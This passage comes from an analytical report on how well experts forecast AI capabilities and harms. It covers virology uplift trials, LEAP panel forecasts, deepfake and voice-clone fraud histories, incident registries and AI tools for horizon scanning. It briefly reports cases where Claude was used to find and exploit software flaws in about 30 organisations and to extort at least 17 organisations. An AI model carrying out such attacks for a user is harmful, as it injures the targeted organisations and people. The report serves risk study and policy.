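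The median respondent did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared models with virologists and found that o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

The experts' two estimates are consistent only if they thought a model was unlikely to pass the test by early 2026. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model passes by then, can give an early pass at most a 20% chance (0.3 divided by 1.5), even if they think the risk is otherwise zero. Group medians need not be as consistent as one person's beliefs, but the calculation shows how much the reassuring 0.3% depended on expecting slow progress.

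The experts may have assumed that any model able to pass the test would also be a great help in a laboratory. A later trial gives reason to doubt that, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the trial, in which the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Before the results were in, 77 people predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three core tasks.

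| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but here they greatly overestimated how useful models would be in the lab. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, although Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small.

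The trial was also small, with percentages that match 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. A standard formula gives a range of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate with language models, which excludes the median forecast of 27% but is consistent with a modest benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, people with limited training who used language models performed at or above expert level on computer-based biology.

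After learning the laboratory result, the respondents who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a slow increase, and forecasts of slow improvement in AI have a poor record.

### The record to October 2026

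The most recent scoring is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

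Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, by METR's measure, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but they passed that in July.

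The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of those problems by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

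Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal steps rather than double at regular intervals. A score that starts at 2% reaches 32% after doubling four times, but only 10% if it gains two points each time. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and he says his forecasts then improved.

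He chose which forecasts to discuss, so they are not a neutral sample, and many of them concern benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. But the tournament and the virology study found the same error with different people and questions, so his selection is unlikely to explain it.

A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted superintelligence within about three years. Grading their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as expected, and raised this to about 75% in a July update. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

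### Why capability is easier to forecast than harm

Many people measure benchmark scores in the same way, so forecasters can plot them and extend the trend. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. But a short series of figures may not be enough for an accurate forecast, as the case of revenue shows.

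Harm also depends on what people do with a capable model. An AI-assisted epidemic would require someone to want to cause one, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release a pathogen that spreads. The virology test measured knowledge relevant to one of those steps, and the novices still struggled in the laboratory. People can intervene at the other steps. In the institute's study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasts of the harm therefore have to account for what companies and legislatures will do.

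People who forecast benchmark results can find out within months that they were wrong, but those who forecast rare harms get almost no feedback. If the annual chance of a major epidemic were 0.3%, a decade without one would have a probability of 97%. At 1.5%, the probability would still be 86%. A decade without a major epidemic is therefore very weak evidence about which estimate is right. It would take about 190 such years for the record to be ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

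Some effects of AI can still be predicted. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Common harms counted every year, such as reported fraud, are also closer to benchmarks than to pandemics, because forecasters have a series of past figures to work from.

### When forecasts run late

When forecasters expect a capability too late, governments have less time to prepare for it. A government that read the virology forecasts in early 2025 might have planned to make DNA screening compulsory in January 2030. That would have been on time according to the forecasts, but more than four years after a model gained the capability.

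Under the cost-loss rule, if an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards in the institute's study would be worth about $8.5 billion a year, because they would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. This assumes AI that can enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which the 2025 trial suggests was then a long way off. But if a government expected such AI in 2035 and it arrived in 2028, going without the safeguards for those seven years would have an expected cost of about $60 billion.

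A bias that usually runs in one direction is easier to allow for than random error. Planners could prepare for the date by which forecasters see a 10% or 20% chance of a capability, instead of the median date. They could also set a safeguard to take effect when a model passes a given test, whatever the year. More frequent forecasts would help too, and they need not cost much now that AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on one set of test questions, as the institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

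Making every AI forecast more dramatic by a fixed amount would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and the mathematical olympiad, but worsened those for SWE-bench and public concern, and made the laboratory forecasts much worse. The evidence supports predicting that models will pass tests sooner, but not a matching increase in the probability of every harm those tests are meant to anticipate.

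### Forecasts still open

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of harm from AI, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

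The panel also estimated when such an event would happen, assuming it happened at all. On that assumption, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's overall probability of the event gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and 18% and 35% for superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different questions, but treating the 25% and 50% as unconditional probabilities would overstate the near-term risk.

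For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median depended heavily on the speed of progress:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so a reader might reasonably give the second row more weight than the panel would. The figures in each row are harder to judge, because forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament showed no link to their views on long-run risk.

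Other experts are more alarmed. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one leading to catastrophe would be 85%. But MIT used a lower threshold for catastrophe, counting any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so the two panels disagree less than they appear to.

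One LEAP question already shows how much wording matters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The question stayed open because the models had already been released, but an official who had asked whether governments would soon step in might have considered it answered.

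The cybercrime forecasts will be among the first that anyone can score. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion by 2031. Scorers will first have to decide whether progress was slow or rapid.

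## AI harms traced back to earlier warnings

Forecasters can estimate cybercrime losses because the FBI already counts them. But to learn whether anyone notices a new kind of harm in time, researchers have to start with harms that have already happened and look for earlier warnings. Starting from famous warnings would favor the successes, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

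The four harms traced below are sexual deepfakes, fraud with cloned voices or faces, AI-aided attacks on software flaws, and psychological harm from chatbot companions. A warning counts as specific if it named the technology, what people would do with it and whom it would hurt. Earlier published warnings may have been forgotten, so the true lead times could be longer.

### Sexual deepfakes

Specialists predicted convincing fake video, but they expected it in politics. In *The Future of Faking Audio and Video* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that fake recordings would make propaganda easier and that he had no good solution. The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow had invented one of the main techniques for generating realistic images. On 7 November 2017, he told a conference that AI might set back the way people consume news by a century, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI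 Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017).

Deepfake abuse had already begun when the journalist Samantha Cole (2017) warned about it in *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the first Reddit forum for deepfakes to 2 November 2017. Its users pasted the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Cole's article appeared 39 days later, on 11 December, and VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* calls it the first in-depth article on the subject. Cole warned that fabricating such videos would soon be trivially easy. About five weeks after her article appeared, users had an app that ran the software for them.

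Cole's article did give some warning for women who were not famous. A year later, apps could "strip" the clothes from a photograph of any woman (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Reddit and several other sites had cracked down on deepfakes by early 2018. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thought this had probably slowed the spread, at least among less skilled users, but it did not stop it. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The United States did not pass a federal law against publishing such images without consent until May 2025.

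### Cloned voices and faces

In a 2018 report that followed a workshop in Oxford, Brundage and 25 co-authors noted that companies were already selling software that imitated individual voices. They saw no obvious reason why its output could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. They expected criminals to use it for impersonation and thought an AI system might eventually pose as someone else in a video chat. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review from early 2019, describes a related fraud in which criminals first use AI to collect personal data, for instance through fake friends on social media, and then forge an identity that convinces a bank to make a payment.

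The first well-known case came in March 2019, 13 months after the 2018 warning, when the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the case that August. The evidence that the caller used AI came from the company's insurer, so it is weaker than the evidence for the loss. The video version came almost six years after the warning, in January 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

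Officials made little use of the time they had. The US Federal Trade Commission warned families about cloned voices in March 2023, and in December 2024 the FBI advised them to agree on a secret word. Either agency could have given that advice in 2018, since a secret word costs almost nothing and works however good the software is.

### Attacks on software flaws

Brundage and colleagues also expected attackers to use AI to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. They could point to a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which programs attacked one another automatically, although the winner did poorly against human experts. They also cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. The prediction would also have been hard to score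 because, as the researchers pointed out, investigators often cannot tell an AI-assisted attack from one that uses human labour or simple automation.

The first well-documented campaign of this kind came in September 2025, more than seven and a half years after the 2018 warning. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude looked for flaws in the targets' systems and wrote its own code to exploit them.

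A more precise warning followed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

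Anthropic's warning was much better founded than the 2018 warning because it came from testing a finished model. But it gave defenders only about two months before a similar model was on general sale. Nobody can say how many attacks an unrestricted release in April would have caused, so the decision to restrict the release can't be counted as a correct forecast or a false alarm.

### Chatbot companions

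The oldest warning about chatbots dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with ELIZA, his simple conversation program of the 1960s, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He identified the mechanism long before anyone sold artificial companions, so regulators could not have acted on his warning at the time because there was no product to regulate.

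A more usable warning came in December 2021, when Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people who see a chatbot as human-like may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. A year later, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) published a study of posts by users of the companion app Replika and described mental health harms from emotional dependence. Some users felt the chatbot had needs of its own that they had to meet. The posts dated from 2017 to 2021, so the harm had begun before DeepMind's warning.

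In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked intensively with a chatbot for weeks. His widow blamed the chatbot, but one case cannot show how much the chatbot contributed. After more deaths and several lawsuits, the company Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and a California law has required companion chatbot services since January 2026 to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

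| Harm | Earliest specific warning | Date or probability given | First documented harm | Lead time | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 (Cole) | Neither | November 2017 | None (39 days late) | Site bans by early 2018; US federal law in 2025 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | February 2018 (Brundage and colleagues) | Roughly five years; no probability | March 2019 | 13 months | Official advice to families in 2023 and 2024 |
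| Fraud with a cloned face on a video call | February 2018 (Brundage and colleagues) | "Eventually"; no probability | January 2024 | 5 years 11 months | The same advice |
| AI-aided attacks on software flaws | February 2018 (Brundage and colleagues) | Roughly five years; no probability | September 2025 | 7 years 7 months | Restricted release of Mythos in 2026 |
| Harm from chatbot companions | December 2021 (Weidinger and colleagues) | Neither | 2022, from posts going back to 2017 | About a year before the study, but after the first posts | Limits for minors in 2025; California law in 2026 |

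None of the warnings included a probability. The two harms with little or no lead time depended most on what ordinary users chose to do. Security researchers can work out what a thief or a spy would want from a new tool, and some had built working demonstrations by 2018, but few considered what hobbyists on Reddit would want.

Responses were slow whether or not the warnings came early. Warnings about attacks on software flaws had the longest lead time, but Anthropic restricted its Mythos model only after building it. For sexual deepfakes, the main delay came after the harm was widely known.

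### The 2018 and 2020 scans against the record

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues describe 19 kinds of malicious use of AI in digital, physical and political security. They considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They called the scenarios illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, and accepted that some might prove technically impossible in that time.

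University College London (UCL) took a longer view. UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) describes a two-day exercise in which 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government assessed 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. They rated each crime for harm, criminal profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers averaged the ratings, put them on a common scale with a mean of zero, and combined them:

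threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

If a crime scores 1.5 for achievability and 1 for difficulty of defeat, those sum to 2.5. If it scores −1.5 for harm and 0 for profit, those sum to −1.5. Its threat score is the lower sum, −1.5, so a crime ranks highly only if it is both feasible and damaging. The scores rank crimes relative to each other but don't give the probability of any of them.

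| Item | Where it appeared | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with fake audio or video | 2018; ranked first in 2020 | Came true from 2019 |
| Phishing messages tailored to each victim | 2018; high concern in 2020 | Came true, though nobody knows what share of phishing uses AI |
| AI-aided attacks on software | 2018; medium concern in 2020 | Came true, but after the five-year period of the 2018 report |
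| Fake videos of political leaders | 2018; part of the top item in 2020 | Came true, for example with a fake surrender by Ukraine's president in March 2022 |
| Blackmail on a large scale | High concern in 2020 | Partly true: in 2025 a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations |
| Driverless vehicles as terrorist weapons | 2018; high concern in 2020 | No known attack, but the UCL period runs to 2035 |
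| Small robots that help burglars | Low concern in 2020 | No sign that it has become common |

Both groups' warnings about deception and software held up well, but their warnings about robots held up less well. In one of the 2018 scenarios, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills Germany's finance minister, and no similar attack is known to have happened. It is also too easy to call the warnings successful, because neither group said how common or costly a crime had to become for a warning to count as correct.

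The harm at the top of the UCL ranking had already occurred by the time the ranking came out. The workshop took place in February 2019, a month before the fraud against the British energy company, but UCL did not publish the ranking until August 2020. A news story about AI-written text that broke during the workshop also shaped the discussion, and the organisers thought it underlined how achievable AI-written fake news was.

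Both lists of threats omit three serious harms: sexual deepfakes, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and psychological harm from AI companions. Brundage and colleagues mentioned sexual deepfakes only as a development that occurred while they were writing, and treated them mainly as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust video. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* names AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, along with financial crime, as one of the areas where AI-enabled crime is accelerating most clearly.

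Both documents omit AI companions partly because of their scope. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded unintended harms, and UCL was looking for crimes, so it would be unfair to call either group inaccurate for the omission. But a government that relied on both documents would still have had no warning about companions.

The way UCL's participants judged harm may partly explain why they left out sexual deepfakes. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because, although it is extremely damaging to individuals, they thought it could not operate at scale. Sexual deepfakes also hurt one person at a time, but an app lets thousands of people each choose a victim. Scope does not explain the omission, since participants could include acts that were not yet illegal.

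### The expected flood of election deepfakes

In January 2024, as dozens of countries prepared for elections that year, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Many commentators expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes. An early case seemed to confirm their fears that month, when New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

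The expected flood of AI-generated election fakes did not appear in 2024, at least in public. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 that went viral during Britain's general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections.

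In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined political uses of AI from around the world and judged that half had no deceptive intent. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost little to produce without AI. They argued that cheap fakes were already plentiful, so making them slightly cheaper changed little.

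Defenders of the warning reply that it prompted precautions. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that its restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and 20 technology companies signed an agreement to combat deceptive election content. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President Biden.

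The rejected requests show that people wanted such images, but many of the requests were probably jokes. Anyone determined to deceive could have used freely available software without such a filter. The precautions probably prevented some fakes, but they can't easily explain why so few appeared from tools they did not cover. The better explanation is that the forecasters correctly predicted what the technology could do but overestimated how much difference it would make.

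The evidence has gaps, however. Researchers counted fakes that spread publicly, so they would have missed many that people shared in private messages. They also could not measure whether convincing fakes make it easier for people to deny genuine recordings, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018. And most of those who warned of a flood of fakes did not say how many would count as a flood.

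### Why four cases give no accuracy rate

Specific warnings came before the first documented harm in three of the four cases, counting cloned voices and faces as one. If the four were a random sample of AI harms, that would be a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 95%. But they are well-known cases, and people may be more likely to have written about such harms in advance.

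The score also depends on small decisions. If the first harm from AI companions dates from the earliest Replika posts, DeepMind's warning came too late and the score falls to 50%. If Weizenbaum's 1976 remark counts as a specific warning, the score returns to 75%, with a lead time of about four decades.

Someone who looks for an earlier warning about a harm that has already happened will nearly always find one. Suppose writers have published 1,000 loosely worded warnings about AI, and each has a 0.5% chance of matching a given harm by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A reader could then find an apparent prediction of almost any harm, even if none of the writers had any foresight.

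The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that proved correct, is even harder to calculate because it requires counting all the warnings that did not come true. Warnings about election deepfakes may be among them, but nobody has collected the others. Adding more harms to the table would not help, because it lists only harms that occurred.

### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases could help with some of these problems. The AI Incident Database groups news reports by event, and the OECD's monitor uses clustered news to track incidents and hazards. They could supply more harms than anyone would remember, and a researcher could draw a random sample from them, but the sample would represent only reported harms.

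*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures involving AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records. They then separated cases of actual harm from cases where someone had only shown that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | Actual harm |
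|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that someone disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% depends mostly on how many researchers publish their findings. If they added 200 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 27%, although AI agents would be no safer. A single prolific source can also shift the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

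Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents are running without trouble. They note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limit. The registry also counts a campaign that harms thousands of people as one record, the same as a failure that harms one person.

The registry excludes deepfakes, so it would not contain two of the harms in the case histories. Broader databases include them but still depend on somebody making the case public. A company that loses money to a voice-cloning scam may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a victim of sexual deepfakes may not know the images exist. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may never connect their distress to it.

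Unreported early cases make lead times look longer than they were. If another company had lost money to a voice-cloning scam in June 2018 and told nobody, the real lead time would have been four months instead of 13.

### Scans that can be scored in 2030

Some recent scans have kept better records, which should make them easier to score later. One is MIT's Delphi study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which included 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

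For every risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that these institutions would take practical, affordable steps. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the averages were 21% and 12%.

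These are probabilities with a deadline, which neither the 2018 nor the 2020 scan included. Without new safeguards, 18 risks at 10% or more and six above 5% imply at least 2.1 expected catastrophic outcomes by September 2030, a total that someone can check. The total holds even if the risks are linked, but links would make it more likely that several happen together or that none happen. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen.

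Scoring the answers will still be difficult, partly because some kinds of catastrophe, such as damage to democracy, are intangible. On the financial scale, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. The risks also overlap. If AI helps someone build a biological weapon, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

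Scorers will also have to decide which of the two assumptions came true. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe, the experts' 21.5% forecast, which assumed that governments would do nothing new, earns a Brier score of 0.046. That is about three times worse than the 0.014 earned by their 12% forecast, which assumed safeguards. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly to avoid steering the experts, and acknowledge that different people may have imagined different policies.

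Two of the harms in the case histories are hard to see in the results. MIT puts sexual imagery in the same category as fraud, scams and blackmail, so the study has no separate forecast for it. Emotional dependence on AI falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", which ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture. Harms that ruin individual lives will rank low on a scale that reserves its top level for a million deaths, much as stalking did in UCL's ranking.

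*A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, by Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, is less precise about probability but much better at recording the issues it rejected. The scan brought together 27 experts from Britain and the United States, 21 of whom submitted a total of 72 issues. Beard, Roehrick and colleagues asked each participant to examine ten issues and rate the likelihood, timing and novelty of each.

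After two online workshops in September 2025, the organisers cut the list to 40 items. The participants then scored these for importance and timing, and the organisers used the first 11 responses to cut the list to 31. They adjusted for some people giving higher or more varied scores than others, and published the top 14. They expected seven to emerge within five years, including the loss of basic skills among students who leave their thinking to AI. They expected the other seven later, including AI learning companions that become students' main educational relationships.

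Beard and colleagues published the full list of 72 issues with the results of each stage, so in 2030 outside judges could run the blind comparison that the conservation scans have never had. They could measure sensitivity and specificity among the submitted issues, and the hit rate for the final 14. They could also use the early likelihood ratings to check whether the experts had rated the right issues as likely before discussion.

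The judges would first have to rewrite many of the issues. "Equity gaps in access to AI literacy" already existed in 2025, so it would count as a hit even though no one had predicted it. The issue that students need to develop skills to help society reduce existential risk is a recommendation, so it cannot turn out true or false. The issue about learning companions could become a question such as "By September 2030, will a national survey find that more than half of British undergraduates seek academic help from AI more often than from teaching staff?" The experts expected that change to take more than five years, so a yes would mean it came sooner than they expected.

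## Experiments with language models as horizon scanners

Language models can read far more than the experts on a horizon-scanning panel, and they could take over collecting documents, filtering and grouping them, and proposing risks that nobody has listed yet. The first two tasks are easier to test, because researchers can compare a tool's choices with those a human analyst made. Researchers can't check a newly proposed risk against the outcome until it happens or fails to, so they have mostly asked people how convincing it sounds.

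### What foresight teams use AI for

Many teams have started using AI without waiting for the tests. In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries, and two-thirds said they already used AI in their work. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports that 60% of these users applied it to horizon scanning, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. The organisers recruited respondents through three professional networks, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the share among all practitioners could be lower.

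Most users gave AI simple research tasks, such as summarising documents. A smaller group had it suggest ideas or criticise drafts, and very few had built it into the whole process. The benefit mentioned most often was saving time (39%). The white paper's only figure for this is a speed-up of about 10% to 15%, and it gives no measurements to support it.

Respondents' most common worry, which 30% raised, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% complained that they could not see where an answer came from and had to check everything, and 10% mentioned bias, including a reliance on English-language and Western sources. Some also thought AI struggles to find unlikely or unknown developments because it is built on existing knowledge. If they are right, a model would speed up the routine parts of a scan but add little to the search for anything new.

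### Collecting documents

In 2018, a team at Britain's public health agency spent half of each day looking through nearly 100 online sources for rumours of disease. The agency has since experimented with language models that scan news reports, remove duplicates and record which disease or symptom each report describes, and where and when it occurred. The reports come from GDELT, a database of news in more than 100 languages. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, a review of how AI could help at each stage of a scan. They give no figures for the hours it saved or the outbreaks it missed.

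The NIHR Innovation Observatory, the UK's national scanning centre for health technology, has built a tool called SCANAR to collect news articles. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain that the centre's analysts used to run each news search by hand and copy only the articles they considered relevant. SCANAR takes a list of searches, fetches up to 100 Google News results for each and merges the duplicates. It puts the articles that appeared highest in Google's results first, and breaks ties in favour of those that several searches returned.

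SCANAR also saves every article it finds, including those the analysts later reject, so the centre could publish the lists of rejected signals that most of its reports have lacked. The ranking is less suitable for horizon scanning. An early report in a little-read outlet may appear on Google's tenth page for only one search, and SCANAR would rank it near the bottom. Schmidt and colleagues did not time the analysts or count the relevant articles that the searches missed.

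### Filtering what comes in

The centre's second tool, AIDOC, sorts the documents the searches find. An analyst first marks a few as relevant. A neural network trained on scientific papers converts each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and AIDOC puts those most like the marked ones at the top. The analyst labels some of these, and the tool sorts the rest again.

The fullest version also includes a conventional text classifier and a small language model from OpenAI, which checks each document once against the scan's written criteria. Each document the language model accepts gets 1 added to its similarity score, which otherwise lies between 0 and 1, so almost all accepted documents rank above every rejected one.

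To test AIDOC, Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 completed horizon scans and four published research reviews, running each 15 times in different random orders. They measured how much reading the tool would have saved by the time an analyst had found 95% of the relevant documents. For example, an analyst who had to read the top 40% of the list would save 55 percentage points, because finding as many relevant documents in a random order would mean reading about 95% of it.

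| Scan | Relevant documents | Saving from similarity alone | Saving from the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's health (funding calls) | 5 of 677 | 56% | 86% |
| AI technologies (clinical trials) | 143 of 1,727 | 56% | 76% |
| Health screening (news) | 57 of 261 | 35% | 49% |
| Quantum technologies (news) | 254 of 1,262 | 0.3% | 29% |
| Repurposed medicines (clinical trials) | 74 of 280 | 7% | 3% |

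The abstract gives a saving of about 65%, but this appears to count only irrelevant documents and to leave out the scan of repurposed medicines, where the titles contained too little information for the tool. By the measure in the table, the average saving is 50% across all 16 datasets and 39% across the 12 horizon scans. On four of those 12 scans, the full version saved less than similarity alone.

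Even these savings are theoretical, because during a live scan nobody knows when they have found 95% of the relevant documents. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when to stop reading, the average saving fell to 20%, or just under seven hours for a scan of 1,000 articles that take two minutes each. At its standard setting the rule met its 95% target, so an analyst who followed it could still miss up to one relevant document in 20. Looser settings raised the saving to 27% or 32%, but some runs then found only 93% or 94% of the relevant documents.

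The quantum scan is the most similar to a search for emerging AI risks, since it included technologies that nobody had yet used in health care. With the articles sorted by similarity, an analyst who had read half of them would have found 53% of the relevant ones, barely more than the 50% expected from a random order. The full version raised this to 88%. When Schmidt and colleagues stopped counting 86 distant or only indirectly relevant articles as relevant, the saving rose from 29% to 50%.

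AIDOC therefore had the most trouble with the earliest signals. This was predictable, because it looks for documents like those an analyst has already chosen, and a weak signal differs greatly from what the observer already knows. A language model can apply a written description of what to look for, which may be why it helped so much here. Schmidt and colleagues credit its general knowledge and its ability to process longer texts.

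In each horizon scan, a single analyst had decided which documents were relevant, so the test measures how quickly AIDOC can reproduce one person's choices. If the analyst overlooked an important article, a tool that ranked it at the top would score worse than one that ranked it near the bottom.

### Asking a chatbot for weak signals

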